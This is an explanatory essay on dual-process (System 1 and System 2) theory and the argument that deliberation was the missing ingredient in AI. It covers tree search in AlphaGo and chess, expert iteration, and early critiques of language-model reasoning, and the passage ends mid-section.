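# System 2 Deliberation as the Missing Ingredient in Language Models: the Diagnosis, Its Arrival and What Changed

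## Fast and slow thinking, and the argument that one missing skill holds back the rest

Dual-process theory is the view in psychology that people think in two ways, often called System 1, which is fast, automatic and nearly effortless, and System 2, which is slow, deliberate and tiring. From about 2018, artificial intelligence researchers borrowed these labels to argue that neural networks, the learned programs behind most modern AI, had something like intuition but couldn't work through a problem in steps. If that diagnosis is right and slow reasoning is the only missing ingredient, adding it should make the systems far more capable more or less at once. Developers have since added at least some of it, first in 2022 by prompting language models to write out their steps and then, from 2024, by training them to reason at length, so this prediction can now be tested.

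### From a card puzzle to two systems

*Reasoning, Biases and Dual Processes* (2016) traces the first dual-process theory of reasoning to the British psychologist Peter Wason's studies of a card puzzle. People see four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They must decide which cards to turn over to test the rule that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. Most people choose the cards showing a vowel and an even number, which are the things mentioned in the rule. They don't turn over the card showing an odd number, although a vowel on the other side would prove the rule false.

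Wason and Jonathan Evans published that theory in 1975. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026), a handbook for engineers, they proposed that a fast process picks the cards by surface features, while a slower one attempts a logical analysis but often fails to override the fast one. They also claimed that people often made up the reasons for their choices afterward. In a follow-up experiment that supported this last claim, the experimenters told separate groups that different solutions were correct, and people tended to confidently justify whichever solution they had heard.

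Other psychologists arrived at similar splits in other ways. In 1996, Steven Sloman distinguished an associative system, which works by similarity, from a rule-based system, which works on symbols. His main evidence, again according to Roitman, was that people can hold two contradictory beliefs at once, such as when they accept the logical answer but still feel drawn to another. Sloman thought the two systems run in parallel. In *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, Evans and Stanovich (2013) prefer a model in which the fast process gives a default answer and slow thinking may or may not intervene. Keith Stanovich had introduced the names System 1 and System 2 in 1999 as generic labels for the whole family of theories. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman adopted them in *Maps of Bounded Rationality* (2003), the text of his Nobel lecture in economics, and popularized them in his book *Thinking,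 Fast and Slow* (2011).

*Two Systems in the Mind* (Kahneman, 2012), a talk about that book, illustrates the contrast with two arithmetic problems. The answer to 2 + 2 simply comes to mind. To get 408 for 17 × 24, a person has to recall a procedure from school and carry out its steps while keeping the partial products in memory. The effort increases the area of the pupil by about half and crowds out other demanding work. Very few people could finish the calculation while making a left turn into traffic.

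The best-known example of intuition going wrong is a puzzle used by the psychologist Shane Frederick. Someone pays $1.10 for a bat and a ball, and the bat is $1 dearer than the ball. What is the price of the ball? Nearly everyone first thinks of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. If the ball costs *x* dollars, the bat costs *x* + 1, so 2*x* + 1 = 1.10 and the ball costs 5 cents. Kahneman reports that 47 of 93 students at Princeton and 164 of 293 at the University of Michigan gave the wrong answer. The algebra is easy for such students, so those who got it wrong probably never checked. In *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, Frederick (2005) made a three-item test from problems of this kind to measure how far people resist the first response that occurs to them.

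Intuition is not inferior to deliberation. Kahneman's examples of it include the chess master who walks past a board and announces mate in three, and the experienced nurse who notices the early signs of heart failure. He describes the ease with which thoughts come to mind as a continuum. In his account, practice gradually moves a skill from the slow end towards the fast end, so experts can do at a glance much of what once took them effort.

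### The properties come apart

The theory groups several other properties with speed. Theorists commonly describe fast thinking as effortless, unconscious, automatic and associative, and slow thinking as effortful, conscious, controlled and rule-following. The table of attributes that Evans and Stanovich compiled lists several more contrasts, including parallel versus serial and biased versus correct.

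Keren and Schul (2009), in *Two Is Not Always Better Than One*, questioned both the coherence of two-system theories and the evidence for them. They mainly argued that the features attributed to each system do not reliably occur together. As Roitman summarises the point, a process can be fast yet deliberate, or slow yet automatic. Two years later, Kruglanski and Gigerenzer argued that intuitive and deliberate judgements both follow rules, so following rules does not distinguish them.

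David Melnikoff and John Bargh added in 2018 that nobody had tested whether the features correlate. They also gave counterexamples, several of which appear in *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong. A skilled typist does not consciously monitor the keystrokes, yet never starts typing without intending to. In the bat-and-ball puzzle, no known manipulation gets people to think first of 8 cents or 13 cents, so their first answer is outside their control, which is a mark of System 1. But that answer occurs only to someone who intends to solve the puzzle, and intention is a mark of System 2.

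Evans and Stanovich concede most of this. They call it a fallacy to suppose that fast processing must be intuitive, or that slow thinking always yields the correct response. They defend the theory by narrowing the definition of slow thinking to thinking that draws heavily on working memory (the small store that holds what a person is currently thinking about) and involves "cognitive decoupling", the ability to run through a supposition without mistaking it for the world. Someone who imagines knocking an apple out of a tree with a stone does not come to believe that the apple has fallen. The other features in the bundle usually accompany these but may be absent. *The Mythical Dual-Process Typology* (Pennycook, De Neys and colleagues, 2018), a reply to Melnikoff and Bargh that Evans and Stanovich co-wrote, also argues that a dual-process theory can rest on a single dichotomy, so counterexamples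 to the whole list of features do not refute it. Sherman and Klein (2023), who are less sympathetic to the theory, conclude that researchers have to test which features a given process has.

The defence seems to work, but it gives up the inferences that made the theory attractive. If slow thinking is defined by its use of working memory, then knowing that a person thought slowly no longer settles whether the thinking was conscious, rule-following or correct. Evans and Stanovich also dropped the names System 1 and System 2, because these suggest two definite places in the brain. Kahneman kept the names, with an apology to his colleagues. He told his audience that the systems are "fictitious characters", and that he used them because people find it easier to think about agents than about types of process.

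This matters more when the labels are applied to machines, where we can't assume that even the typical correlations hold. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, has proposed that deep learning mainly does what System 1 does. Roitman calls today's language models "quintessential System 2 machines" because they produce their output serially, one piece after another, and can write out steps. The systems changed between the two statements, but much of the disagreement comes from focusing on different properties of the two systems. A reader who learns that a model "now has System 2" may well assume it has all the listed properties, including control and correctness, when the evidence shows only that it is slow.

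*Reasoning on a Spectrum* (Ziabari, Ghazizadeh and colleagues, 2025) tests the effect of reasoning style separately from that of answer length. The researchers assembled 2,000 questions around ten known mental shortcuts, each with an intuitive answer and an analytical one, and edited the answers until both kinds had nearly the same average length, 82 and 84 tokens (words or pieces of words). They then trained two small language models to prefer one style or the other. The models trained towards the analytical style did better at arithmetic and symbolic puzzles, and those trained towards the intuitive style did better at common-sense questions. The style of the training answers therefore had an effect that their length cannot explain. The separation is imperfect, because the analytical models wrote longer answers when tested.

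Serial computation is the property of slow thinking that carries over to machines most easily, because one can count it. In this narrow sense, a machine deliberates when it does extra sequential computation before answering, either as written steps or as search. The LessWrong essay *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning* gives a reason to think this might be enough to matter. It argues that human slow thinking consists largely of fast steps that working memory chains together. Asked for 17 × 24, a person may see at once that 10 × 24 is 240, store that, work out that 7 × 24 is 168, and add the two. The argument is informal and rests on introspection and a few worked cases, but if it is roughly right, a system with good intuitions lacks only a place to keep intermediate results and some way of choosing the next step.

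### How a machine comes to its answer

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. It takes in a prompt, the text that a user supplies, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. One run of the network from input to output is a forward pass. The surrounding program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. For a prompt *x* and an answer made of tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₜ, the probability of the whole answer is

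p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

and an answer of *t* tokens takes *t* forward passes. In a standard network, a single pass does about the same amount of work whether the question is 2 + 2 or 17 × 24. A model that must begin its answer immediately has one pass in which to find the first token. A model that first writes 200 tokens of working has 200 further passes, and each of them can use what the earlier ones wrote. The text on the page does for the model roughly what working memory does for a person.

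Training compute is the computation used to adjust a network's internal numbers before anyone uses the model. Running the finished model takes inference compute, and every question requires more of it. Deliberation uses inference compute, so a developer who wants better answers can use a larger training run, let the model think for longer, or do some of each.

Most of a language model's training raises the probability of the token that came next in existing text. Reinforcement learning needs no text to copy. The system acts and receives a score, and training makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. The result is a policy, a learned function that maps a situation to an action without looking ahead. A chess policy maps a board position to a move, much as a master can choose a move at a glance. A language model is also a policy, with the text so far as the situation and the next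 token as the action.

Search means exploring possible continuations and comparing them before choosing one. A chess program that searches will try a move, then the opponent's replies, then its own answers to those. With 30 possible moves at each turn, looking three turns ahead means examining 30 × 30 × 30 = 27,000 positions. A good policy picks out the moves worth examining, and with three candidates per turn the program examines only 27 positions. Intuition (the policy) and deliberation (the search) are complements, because better intuition lets the program search further ahead with the same amount of computation.

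### Six skills and a product

The missing-ingredient argument is that when one necessary skill is absent, supplying it makes overall capability jump. We can see what this depends on in a simple model where a task needs six skills: understanding the request, knowing the facts, reasoning, operating software, keeping track of a long job, and judging when the job is done. Each skill has some probability of succeeding, the skills fail independently, and the task fails if any one of them does. The chance of success is then the product of the six probabilities.

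| Each of the other five skills | Reasoning | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 5.9% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 53.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 2.8% |

With the other five skills at 0.9, improving reasoning from poor to good raises success from about 6%, too low for anyone to rely on, to 53%. With the other five at 0.5, the same improvement also multiplies success by nine, but only to 3%, and a user would hardly notice. The multiplier depends only on reasoning, but the gain in percentage points also depends on the product of the other five skills, which is 0.59 in the first case and 0.03 in the second.

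So the argument needs evidence both that a system reasons badly and that it does everything else well, and the second is easier to assume than to show. The order in which skills improve can also mislead. If the system stuck at 3%, with reasoning at 0.9 and the five other skills at 0.5, has those five raised to 0.9, its success rate rises to 53%. Whoever improved those five skills will appear to have found the missing ingredient, even though reasoning was just as necessary in this case as in the other.

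In this model, if the other skills stay fixed, success rises linearly with reasoning, so it jumps only if reasoning does. Success can change more abruptly when a task uses the same skill many times. If a job takes ten reasoning steps and every step must be right, the chance of completing it is 3% when each step succeeds with probability 0.7, 35% at 0.9 and 90% at 0.99. Steady improvement in the single step can therefore look to an outside observer like a sudden ability to do long jobs.

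The assumptions are crude, and they can understate or overstate the gain. A system that reasons well may catch its own factual errors, in which case better reasoning also raises the other factors and the product understates the gain. On the other hand, a person can supply the skill a system lacks. If a person supplies flawless reasoning and the system supplies the other five skills at 0.9, the pair already succeeds 59% of the time. A later system that reasons for itself at 0.9 succeeds 53% of the time alone. Its user mostly saves time, which may matter a great deal but is a smaller change than the rise from 6% to 53% suggests.

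### What an abrupt change would look like

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that a grader can score, such as mathematics problems with known answers. Deployed usefulness is what people and firms gain from using a system in real work. Evidence for it comes from trials, usage, spending and finished output.

If the change were abrupt, scores on many benchmarks, plotted by release date, would jump above the earlier trend, while a comparable model without the extra deliberation would stay near it. If the change were gradual, the new models would score about what the earlier trend predicted, or the trend would steepen over a year or two without a jump. A single test is weak evidence for either, because it only separates systems near its level of difficulty, and a smoothly improving series of models can go from 5% to 95% on it in a short time.

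In deployment, the clearest sign of an abrupt change would be a randomised trial in which workers given the newer system got much more done than workers given the older one. Other signs would be firms handing over kinds of work they had previously kept back, and finished output rising within months. If the change were gradual, effects would grow somewhat with each release and adoption would continue on its existing trend. Usage and spending are harder to interpret than trials because they also depend on price and marketing. They can rise steeply when a system's reasoning hasn't changed, or lag years behind a real improvement while firms reorganise their work around it.

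Benchmark scores and usefulness can also diverge when one skill improves. A typical benchmark question includes all the information needed to solve it and asks for one answer that a grader can check, so it mostly tests reasoning and hardly tests the ability to keep track of a long job or find out what a client wants. Suppose reasoning rises from 0.1 to 0.9 in a system whose other five skills stay at 0.5. Its score on a test of pure reasoning rises from 10% to 90%, but the share of real tasks it completes rises only from 0.3% to 3%.

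## 2016–2021: adding search to game-playing networks

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, four games to one. AlphaGo chose its moves by search, guided by two networks. The policy network gave each possible move a probability, and the value network estimated from the position alone who would win. Researchers can switch such a search off and play the move the network rates highest, so games give an unusually clean measure of what deliberation adds to intuition.

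### How the search works

AlphaGo's method, Monte Carlo tree search, builds a tree in which each node is a position and each branch is a move. It grows the tree one position at a time, mostly along the moves that have looked best so far. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes the version in AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 successor that uses a single network. For a position *s*, the network outputs both the move probabilities and a value *v* between −1 (a sure loss for the player to move) and 1 (a sure win).

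For each move *a* in each position *s* of the tree, the program keeps three numbers. P(s, a) is the probability that the network first gave the move, N(s, a) counts how often the search has tried it, and Q(s, a) is the average value of the positions that the search reached through it. One round of search, called a simulation, has four steps:

1. Selection. From the current position, the program follows the move with the highest Q(s, a) + U(s, a), where U is a bonus for exploring. It does the same in the next position, and so on until it comes to one that it has not yet examined.
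2. Expansion. It adds this position to the tree, with an entry for every legal move.
3. Evaluation. The network runs once on the new position. Its probabilities become the P values of the new entries, and *v* estimates who is winning.
4. Backup. The program goes back along the path to the start. For each move on the way, it adds one to N and updates the average Q to include *v*, counted from the side of the player who made that move.

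The bonus comes from what researchers call the PUCT formula:

U(s, a) = c × P(s, a) × √(Σ N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

The sum runs over all moves *b* in the position, so it is the total number of tries so far, and the constant *c* sets how much the program explores. A move gets a large bonus if the network rated it highly or if the search has rarely tried it. As the tries add up, the bonus shrinks and Q decides. Suppose that *c* is 1 and the search has run 100 simulations from a position with three moves:

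| Move | P | N | Q | U | Q + U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 80 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.59 |
| B | 0.2 | 15 | 0.55 | 0.13 | 0.68 |
| C | 0.1 | 5 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.47 |

The network initially rated move A far above move B, but it has rated the positions after B slightly higher, so the next simulation tries B. If B stays ahead, it will eventually be the most-tried move, which is the one the program chooses in serious play. The search can therefore lead to a different move from the one the network first rated highest, even though the same network makes every evaluation.

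### Training the network to imitate its own search

If tree search usually finds better moves than the network alone, the network can be trained on those moves. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, called this method expert iteration and explained it in terms of dual-process theory. They compared a network that picks a move without looking ahead to System 1, and tree search to System 2. They argued that human players improve their intuitions by studying positions at length, and that better intuitions then strengthen their analysis.

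Each round of expert iteration starts with the network playing against itself to produce positions. The search analyses these positions slowly, and the researchers train a new network to match the share of simulations that each move received, not just to pick the move the search chose. If two moves got 52% and 47%, the new network learns that they are about equally good. It then guides the search in the next round.

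Anthony and his co-authors tested this on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. They first trained a network to imitate a plain search, which ran 10,000 simulations per move without a network to guide it. The network alone, with no search, won 87 of 162 games against the search it had imitated. This resembles Kahneman's account of how practice makes a slow skill fast. When they then used the network to guide the search, the guided search won 97% of its games against the plain one. Guided simulations took about twice as long, but a plain search with twice as many simulations won only 56% of games against the original. Most of the gain therefore came from the network directing the search to better moves.

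AlphaGo Zero used essentially the same method, which DeepMind had developed independently, with about 100,000 times as much training computation by the estimate of Anthony and colleagues. Its training minimises

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

for each position. Here *z* is the actual result of the game, π(a) is the share of the search that went to move *a*, and p(a) is the network's own probability for it. The last term keeps the network's internal numbers, θ, small. The program started from random play and saw no human games. After three days of training, it beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0.

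### How much the search was worth

Players of these games measure strength on the Elo scale, which predicts results from the difference between two ratings. A player rated *d* points above an opponent has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as half. A 200-point advantage gives an expected score of about 0.76, and a 400-point advantage gives about 0.91.

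After training a larger network for 40 days, Silver and colleagues held a tournament with five seconds per move. AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185 Elo with search. The same network reached 3,055 without search, when it played the move it rated most probable. The Elo formula translates that 2,130-point gap into about one win in 211,000 games for the version without search. (The paper prints the formula with *e* in place of 10, which would contradict its own statement that 200 points mean a 75% chance of winning.) This figure is an extrapolation, since nobody played that many games, and "almost never" is about as precise as the evidence allows. Even without search, the network rated only 89 points below the version of AlphaGo that had used search to beat the European champion in 2015.

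*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) made the same comparison in chess for AlphaZero, DeepMind's extension of the method to other games, and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program with a similar design. When searching, both programs ran 400 simulations per move.

| Program | Policy network alone | With search | Gap | Expected score of the searching version |
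|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (Go) | 3,055 | 5,185 | 2,130 | 99.9995% |
| AlphaZero (chess) | 1,777 | 2,470 | 693 | 98% |
| Leela Chess Zero (chess) | 2,292 | 2,858 | 566 | 96% |

The ratings for Go and chess come from separate tournaments, so only the gaps bear comparison, and the amount of search also differed.

Poker is harder to search because players can't see each other's cards. In 2015, Claudico, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, lost to four top professionals by 9.1 big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets) per 100 hands, according to *RL for LLMs* (Brown, 2026). Noam Brown, who worked on Claudico as a doctoral student, then helped build Libratus, which searched during play. In January 2017, Libratus beat four top professionals over 120,000 hands of two-player poker, according to Brown's *AI for Imperfect-Information Games*. Pluribus, a 2019 successor that also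 searched during play, beat professionals at six-player poker. Its training cost less than $150.

Brown has since joined the AI company OpenAI, and his account of this work is probably the best-known argument from games for deliberation. In a 2024 talk that VentureBeat reported, he said that letting a bot think for 20 seconds in a hand helped as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. He was recalling his own result, shortly after OpenAI had released a model that reasons before answering. His lecture slides on planning in poker refer to a "medium-sized poker game" in a 2017 paper. If the comparison comes from there, it doesn't describe the full game that Libratus played. He also said that three years of work had enlarged his models only 100-fold, so he probably extended a trend line to reach 100,000. His account is good evidence that search helped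 more than any increase in training he could practically have made, but the 100,000 figure could be off by a lot.

### The exchange rate between training and search

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured this trade-off. He trained about 200 networks of different sizes to play Hex on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, and saved 2,800 snapshots during training. He rated the snapshots by having them play each other, with 1,024 games per pair. The strongest also played a program that plays perfectly on boards of these sizes, which let him set perfect play at zero Elo. All the networks trained with a search tree of 64 nodes. To measure the effect of search, Jones took snapshots for the 9 × 9 board and had them play with trees of 1 to 512 nodes.

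Each tenfold increase in training compute let him cut the search by a factor of about 15 without losing strength, until only one node remained. If that rate held across the whole range, increasing the search from 1 node to 512 would be worth about a 200-fold increase in training compute (15^2.3 is about 500, and 10^2.3 is about 200). That is far below Brown's figure, but the game and the range of search were also much smaller.

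A developer pays for training once but for search at every move, so the better choice depends on how much people will use the program. Suppose training has cost *T* and search will cost *S* over the program's lifetime. Ten times the training with a fifteenth of the search would cost 10*T* + *S*/15, which is less than *T* + *S* only if *S* is more than about 9.6 times *T*. On these numbers, training the program longer makes sense only if people will use it heavily; otherwise, it makes sense to let it search longer.

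Jones had wondered whether playing strength would jump suddenly at some point, but he found no such jumps as he increased training compute or board size. When he increased the search for a given network, its strength followed an S-shaped curve, rising more steeply in the middle and then levelling off. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), a later study of how performance grows with compute, reports that a curve fitted to part of these search results accurately predicted the rest. Jones cautioned that the smoothness might be peculiar to Hex and its simple rules. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites similarly regular gains in Connect Four and Pentago, but these came from more training compute, so they don't show whether gains from search are also smooth in other games.

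The value of search also depends on how good the network already is. In *Policy Gradient Search*, Anthony, Nishihara and colleagues (2019) gave 9 × 9 Hex networks 800 search iterations per move. A network from early in training gained 481 Elo over its own play without search, one from about halfway gained 244, and the finished one gained 171. Part of the decline may be because strong players have little room to improve on such a small board.

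Search produced very large gains in games, and those gains were gradual where researchers varied the search budget. AlphaGo Zero's gap of 2,130 points compares no search with five seconds of it, so the improvement looks like a leap. Increasing the search a little at a time would probably have shown a gradual rise. How abrupt the gains from deliberation look therefore depends partly on how much of it a developer adds at once.

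### Strong chess without search

Later work in chess showed how far a network can go without searching during play. Ruoss and colleagues took positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish 16, a chess engine that does search, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move. They used the resulting 15.3 billion examples to train a network with 270 million parameters (adjustable internal numbers) to predict those estimates. To choose a move, their program runs the network once for each legal move, about 30 forward passes in an average position, and plays the move with the highest score. It never follows a line of play to see what the opponent might do.

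Against human players on the website Lichess, the program reached a rating of 2895 in blitz (fast chess), which is grandmaster level. Against other programs there, it reached only 2299. The researchers suggest that humans resign lost positions while programs play on, that ratings from the two groups may not be comparable, and that programs punish tactical mistakes more severely. The system also used some search in overwhelmingly won positions, where the network often failed to distinguish a quick win from a slow one and sometimes switched between plans. When its top five moves all scored above 99%, Stockfish chose among them. In the researchers' own tournament, the Stockfish setting that had supplied the training data was rated 412 points above the network, which implies an expected score of about 91% against it.

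Networks have improved since. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes a newer Leela network, BT4, as playing at grandmaster level from its policy alone, in one forward pass per move. In the match it reports, BT4 won all five games, but against a human rated above 2100, well below grandmaster level, so the result is weak support for that claim. Engines that search remain much stronger than any human. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela with search, on a different scale from the Lichess ratings.

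More search does not always make up for poor evaluation. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a game in which Stockfish examined 11 billion positions and still judged that it was winning easily. Leela had built a fortress, a defensive set-up that the opponent cannot break, and drew. Leela was searching too, so the game is evidence that better evaluation helps a search, but it is little evidence of how well a network plays without search.

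These results show that a strong player need not deliberate when choosing a move. They are weaker evidence that deliberation was unnecessary altogether, because Ruoss and colleagues' network learned from the equivalent of 8,864 days of search that Stockfish had done beforehand. Learning from a good searcher's answers works when new problems resemble ones it has already analysed, as chess positions do closely enough. For a kind of problem that no existing system solves well, no system can supply good answers to learn from.

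### What games supply that other work often lacks

The search in AlphaGo Zero needs the exact rules of Go. Silver and colleagues list what the program is given from the start, including which moves are legal, what position follows from any sequence of moves, and how to score a finished game. It can therefore simulate a move thousands of times without affecting the real game, and determine with certainty who won each finished simulation. Even in poker, where the opponent's cards are hidden, the rules determine which hands are possible.

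Much open-ended work lacks exact rules, a simulator and an agreed score. A consultant planning a reorganisation can't run it 1,600 times to see how the staff react, and the managers may disagree afterwards about whether it succeeded. Looking ahead is also less reliable than in chess, where the position after ten given moves is certain. If a planner predicts the result of each step correctly 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, a ten-step plan unfolds as predicted only 60% of the time. A search that compares many plans by rough estimates also tends to pick one that it has overestimated, and adding more plans can make this worse.

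The number of possibilities is another obstacle. Monte Carlo tree search works only if it returns to the same positions often enough to average their values, and Anthony and colleagues point out in their 2019 paper that many real problems branch too widely for that. A good policy can reduce the number of actions worth considering, but many chance events may still follow each one.

Some fields, such as formal mathematics and programming, are much closer to games. A formal proof follows exact rules, and a program can check it. Software can be run against tests, although it may pass them all and still not do what its user wanted. These fields are well suited to search and reinforcement learning, and developers later used checkable problems of this kind to train language models to reason at length.

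Games are also unusual because playing strength is itself the useful output. Choosing a good move is almost the whole task, so the other factors in the six-skill model are close to 1, and nearly all of an improvement in reasoning shows up in the result. Drafting a contract, by contrast, also depends heavily on finding out what the client wants.

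## 2018–2021: the diagnosis that neural networks had intuition but no deliberation

Outside games, deep learning had succeeded mostly at tasks that people do without effort, such as recognising a face or a spoken word. Bengio (2019) turned this observation into a research programme in *From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning*, a lecture at the machine learning conference NeurIPS. One of his slides labels System 1 "Current DL" (deep learning) and System 2 "Future DL".

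### What the critics thought was missing

Bengio's System 2 was much more than extra computation. The slide describes it as slow, logical and sequential, but also as conscious and linguistic. The lecture abstract lists reasoning, planning, a grasp of cause and effect, and "systematic generalization", combining familiar concepts in ways not seen in the training data. One of his examples is escaping from a car by breaking the window with a headrest. A person can work this out without having seen it done, because they know what headrests and windows are like.

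In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of deep learning, started instead from the view that networks had no "cognitive models", meaning internal records of the people and things in a situation and of how they change. For example, someone who hears that two books are on a shelf, and then that a friend has added another, now pictures three. Marcus thought networks lacked reasoning too, but he suspected that the bottleneck might be getting the right information to the reasoner rather than the reasoning itself. If so, a system that gained only deliberation would still be unreliable.

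In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then at Google, traced the problem to how researchers measured progress. He argued that developers can make a system skilled at almost any task with enough training data or built-in knowledge, so a high score does not prove intelligence. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and the amount of practice it has had. By this standard, the neural networks of the time did badly, even those that played games well.

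Booch, Fabiano and colleagues (2020), mostly at IBM, relied most directly on Kahneman in *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI*. They drew a "very loose parallel" between System 1 and machine learning, and between System 2 and older methods based on logic, search and planning. They thought AI still lacked many abilities, including common sense, causal analysis, abstraction and generalisation. They also noted that the parallel fails in places, because human intuition includes some common sense and a basic grasp of causes, which machine learning seemed to lack.

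### The failures they pointed to

Marcus's simplest example is a small network trained to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers such as 0010 and 1010. It then copies new even numbers correctly, but when given 1111 it typically outputs 1110. The last digit was always 0 in training, so the network learned to output 0 there, and what it learned about the other digits did not carry over. Marcus had published this result in 1998, and he reported that adding layers did not help.

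He found comparable errors in GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI. When GPT-2 continued a text in which six frogs sit on a log, two leave and three join, it gave the number of frogs as seventeen. When the text said that someone had left clothes at the dry cleaners and not yet collected them, it placed the clothes "at my mom's house". Meena, a Google chatbot trained on almost ten times as much text, named the same band as both its favourite and its least favourite. These are single outputs, so they show that such errors happened, but not how often.

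These errors also probably don't all come from a lack of deliberation. The frog problem takes two steps (6 − 2 = 4, then 4 + 3 = 7), and a model that wrote down the 4 might well have got it right. Meena would have needed to check its answer against what it had just said. But the copying network has learned the wrong rule, and with more time it would presumably apply it again.

Bengio complained more generally that networks needed too much data and too many human-supplied labels, and that they made "stupid errors". TechTalks' *System 2 deep learning* (2019), a report on the lecture, illustrates the need for data with OpenAI's program for the video game Dota, which took 45,000 years' worth of play to beat the world champions. Booch and colleagues listed missing capabilities rather than particular failures.

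Chollet built the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a test of 1,000 puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of grids, before and after some change, such as completing a symmetrical pattern or extending a line until it bounces off an obstacle. The solver must infer the change and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell right within three attempts. The puzzles require only basic notions of objects, counting and geometry, not language or learned facts. Chollet kept 200 of them private so that developers couldn't prepare for them.

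At least one of three people with high IQs had solved each ARC puzzle. Chollet wrote that, to the best of his knowledge, ARC did not appear approachable by any existing machine learning technique, a judgement he based on the test's design rather than on measured scores. He also thought that a program able to solve ARC at a human level could do a wide range of work that requires human reasoning. This is close to a missing-ingredient argument, but Chollet warned that it was "highly speculative". He compared it to the 1970s hope that progress in chess would lead to progress on thinking in general, and acknowledged that nobody had yet shown that ARC scores predict anything else.

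### Whether larger models would be enough

All four expected that something besides larger models would be needed, but with differing confidence. Bengio opened his lecture by questioning the idea that researchers could "just get a bigger brain". Goyal and Bengio argued the point more fully in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020), and in a 2022 revision they still called more data and computing "important but insufficient". Marcus, the most emphatic, wrote that expecting reasoning to emerge from ever larger collections of text was "like waiting for a miracle", and that without explicit internal models AI systems would "forever resemble GPT-2". Chollet expected more data to increase skill, but not the ability to handle new kinds of problem. Booch and colleagues called a combination of learning and logic "the most promising" route, a weaker claim than saying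 the alternative would fail.

The case against scale depends on what Goyal and Bengio call inductive biases, which are assumptions built into a network or its training that make it favour some solutions over others. Every learner needs some, because any finite set of examples fits many rules. The copying network's examples fit both "copy every digit" and "copy the first three digits and write 0". A network built to treat all positions alike would have learned the first rule.

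Goyal and Bengio also describe such assumptions as "training data in disguise". They accept that more data can make up for missing assumptions, though it might take exponentially more, and that built-in assumptions may help less when the dataset is very large. If the copying network had seen odd numbers in training, it would not have needed to generalise to them. Similarly, a model trained on much of the text that people have written may rarely meet a question unlike anything in its training data. Scale could then produce a useful system without solving the problem Bengio identified, which would reappear only on unfamiliar work.

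### Sums and word problems

In May 2020, OpenAI described GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. After seeing a few solved examples in the prompt, the model got 100% of two-digit additions right but only 80.2% of three-digit ones. Its score on subtraction fell from 98.9% for two-digit numbers to 94.2% for three-digit ones. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey of such tests, describes the model's performance on large numbers as poor.

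A person who can add two-digit numbers by the school method can usually add longer ones, because the method repeats the same step for each column. GPT-3 was probably not applying one reliable procedure to each column in this way. It scored 98.9% on two-digit subtraction. If its chance of success were the same in every column, that score would imply about 99.5% per column and about 98.4% on three-digit subtraction, but it scored only 94.2%. The gap is larger still for addition.

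That doesn't establish that the model lacked deliberation in particular, because the survey mentions two other causes. The model receives a long number as a few tokens split at unpredictable places, so its input may not show the columns at all. Its accuracy on a sum also depended heavily on how often the numbers occurred in its training text, which suggests that it was partly recalling answers.

Later models largely overcame this weakness without writing out any steps. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) tested four models with no special training in arithmetic, and they got between 98.5% and 100% of simple additions and subtractions right. One of them made no errors with only 8 billion parameters, less than a twentieth as many as GPT-3. GPT-3 was tested on different sums, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but it turned out that a network can learn to do short sums by intuition.

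Word problems were a harder test, because a model has to decide which steps to take as well as carry them out. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 primary-school-level problems. The OpenAI researchers found that even the largest models did not score well after fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task).

Their remedy used more inference compute. They trained a second model, called a verifier, to judge whether a solution was correct. The first model then wrote many solutions to each problem, and the system submitted the one the verifier rated highest. This improved results significantly and benefited more from additional training data than fine-tuning did.

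This can work even when a model solves a problem only one time in five. If its attempts are independent, 20 of them will include at least one correct solution 99% of the time. Most of the difficulty is then in recognising it. The verifier resembles a value network in Go, except that it compares finished solutions instead of guiding the next step. The method's success means that the models could already reach many of the right answers, but not reliably.

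### The first attempts to supply slow steps

*Improving Coherence and Consistency in Neural Sequence Models with Dual-System, Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2021) based its design on dual-process theory. A neural network generated text, as System 1 might. A small symbolic model of the world kept the text consistent by storing explicit facts and applying rules to them. In Marcus's dry-cleaning example, such a model could record that the clothes are at the cleaners and reject any continuation that puts them somewhere else.

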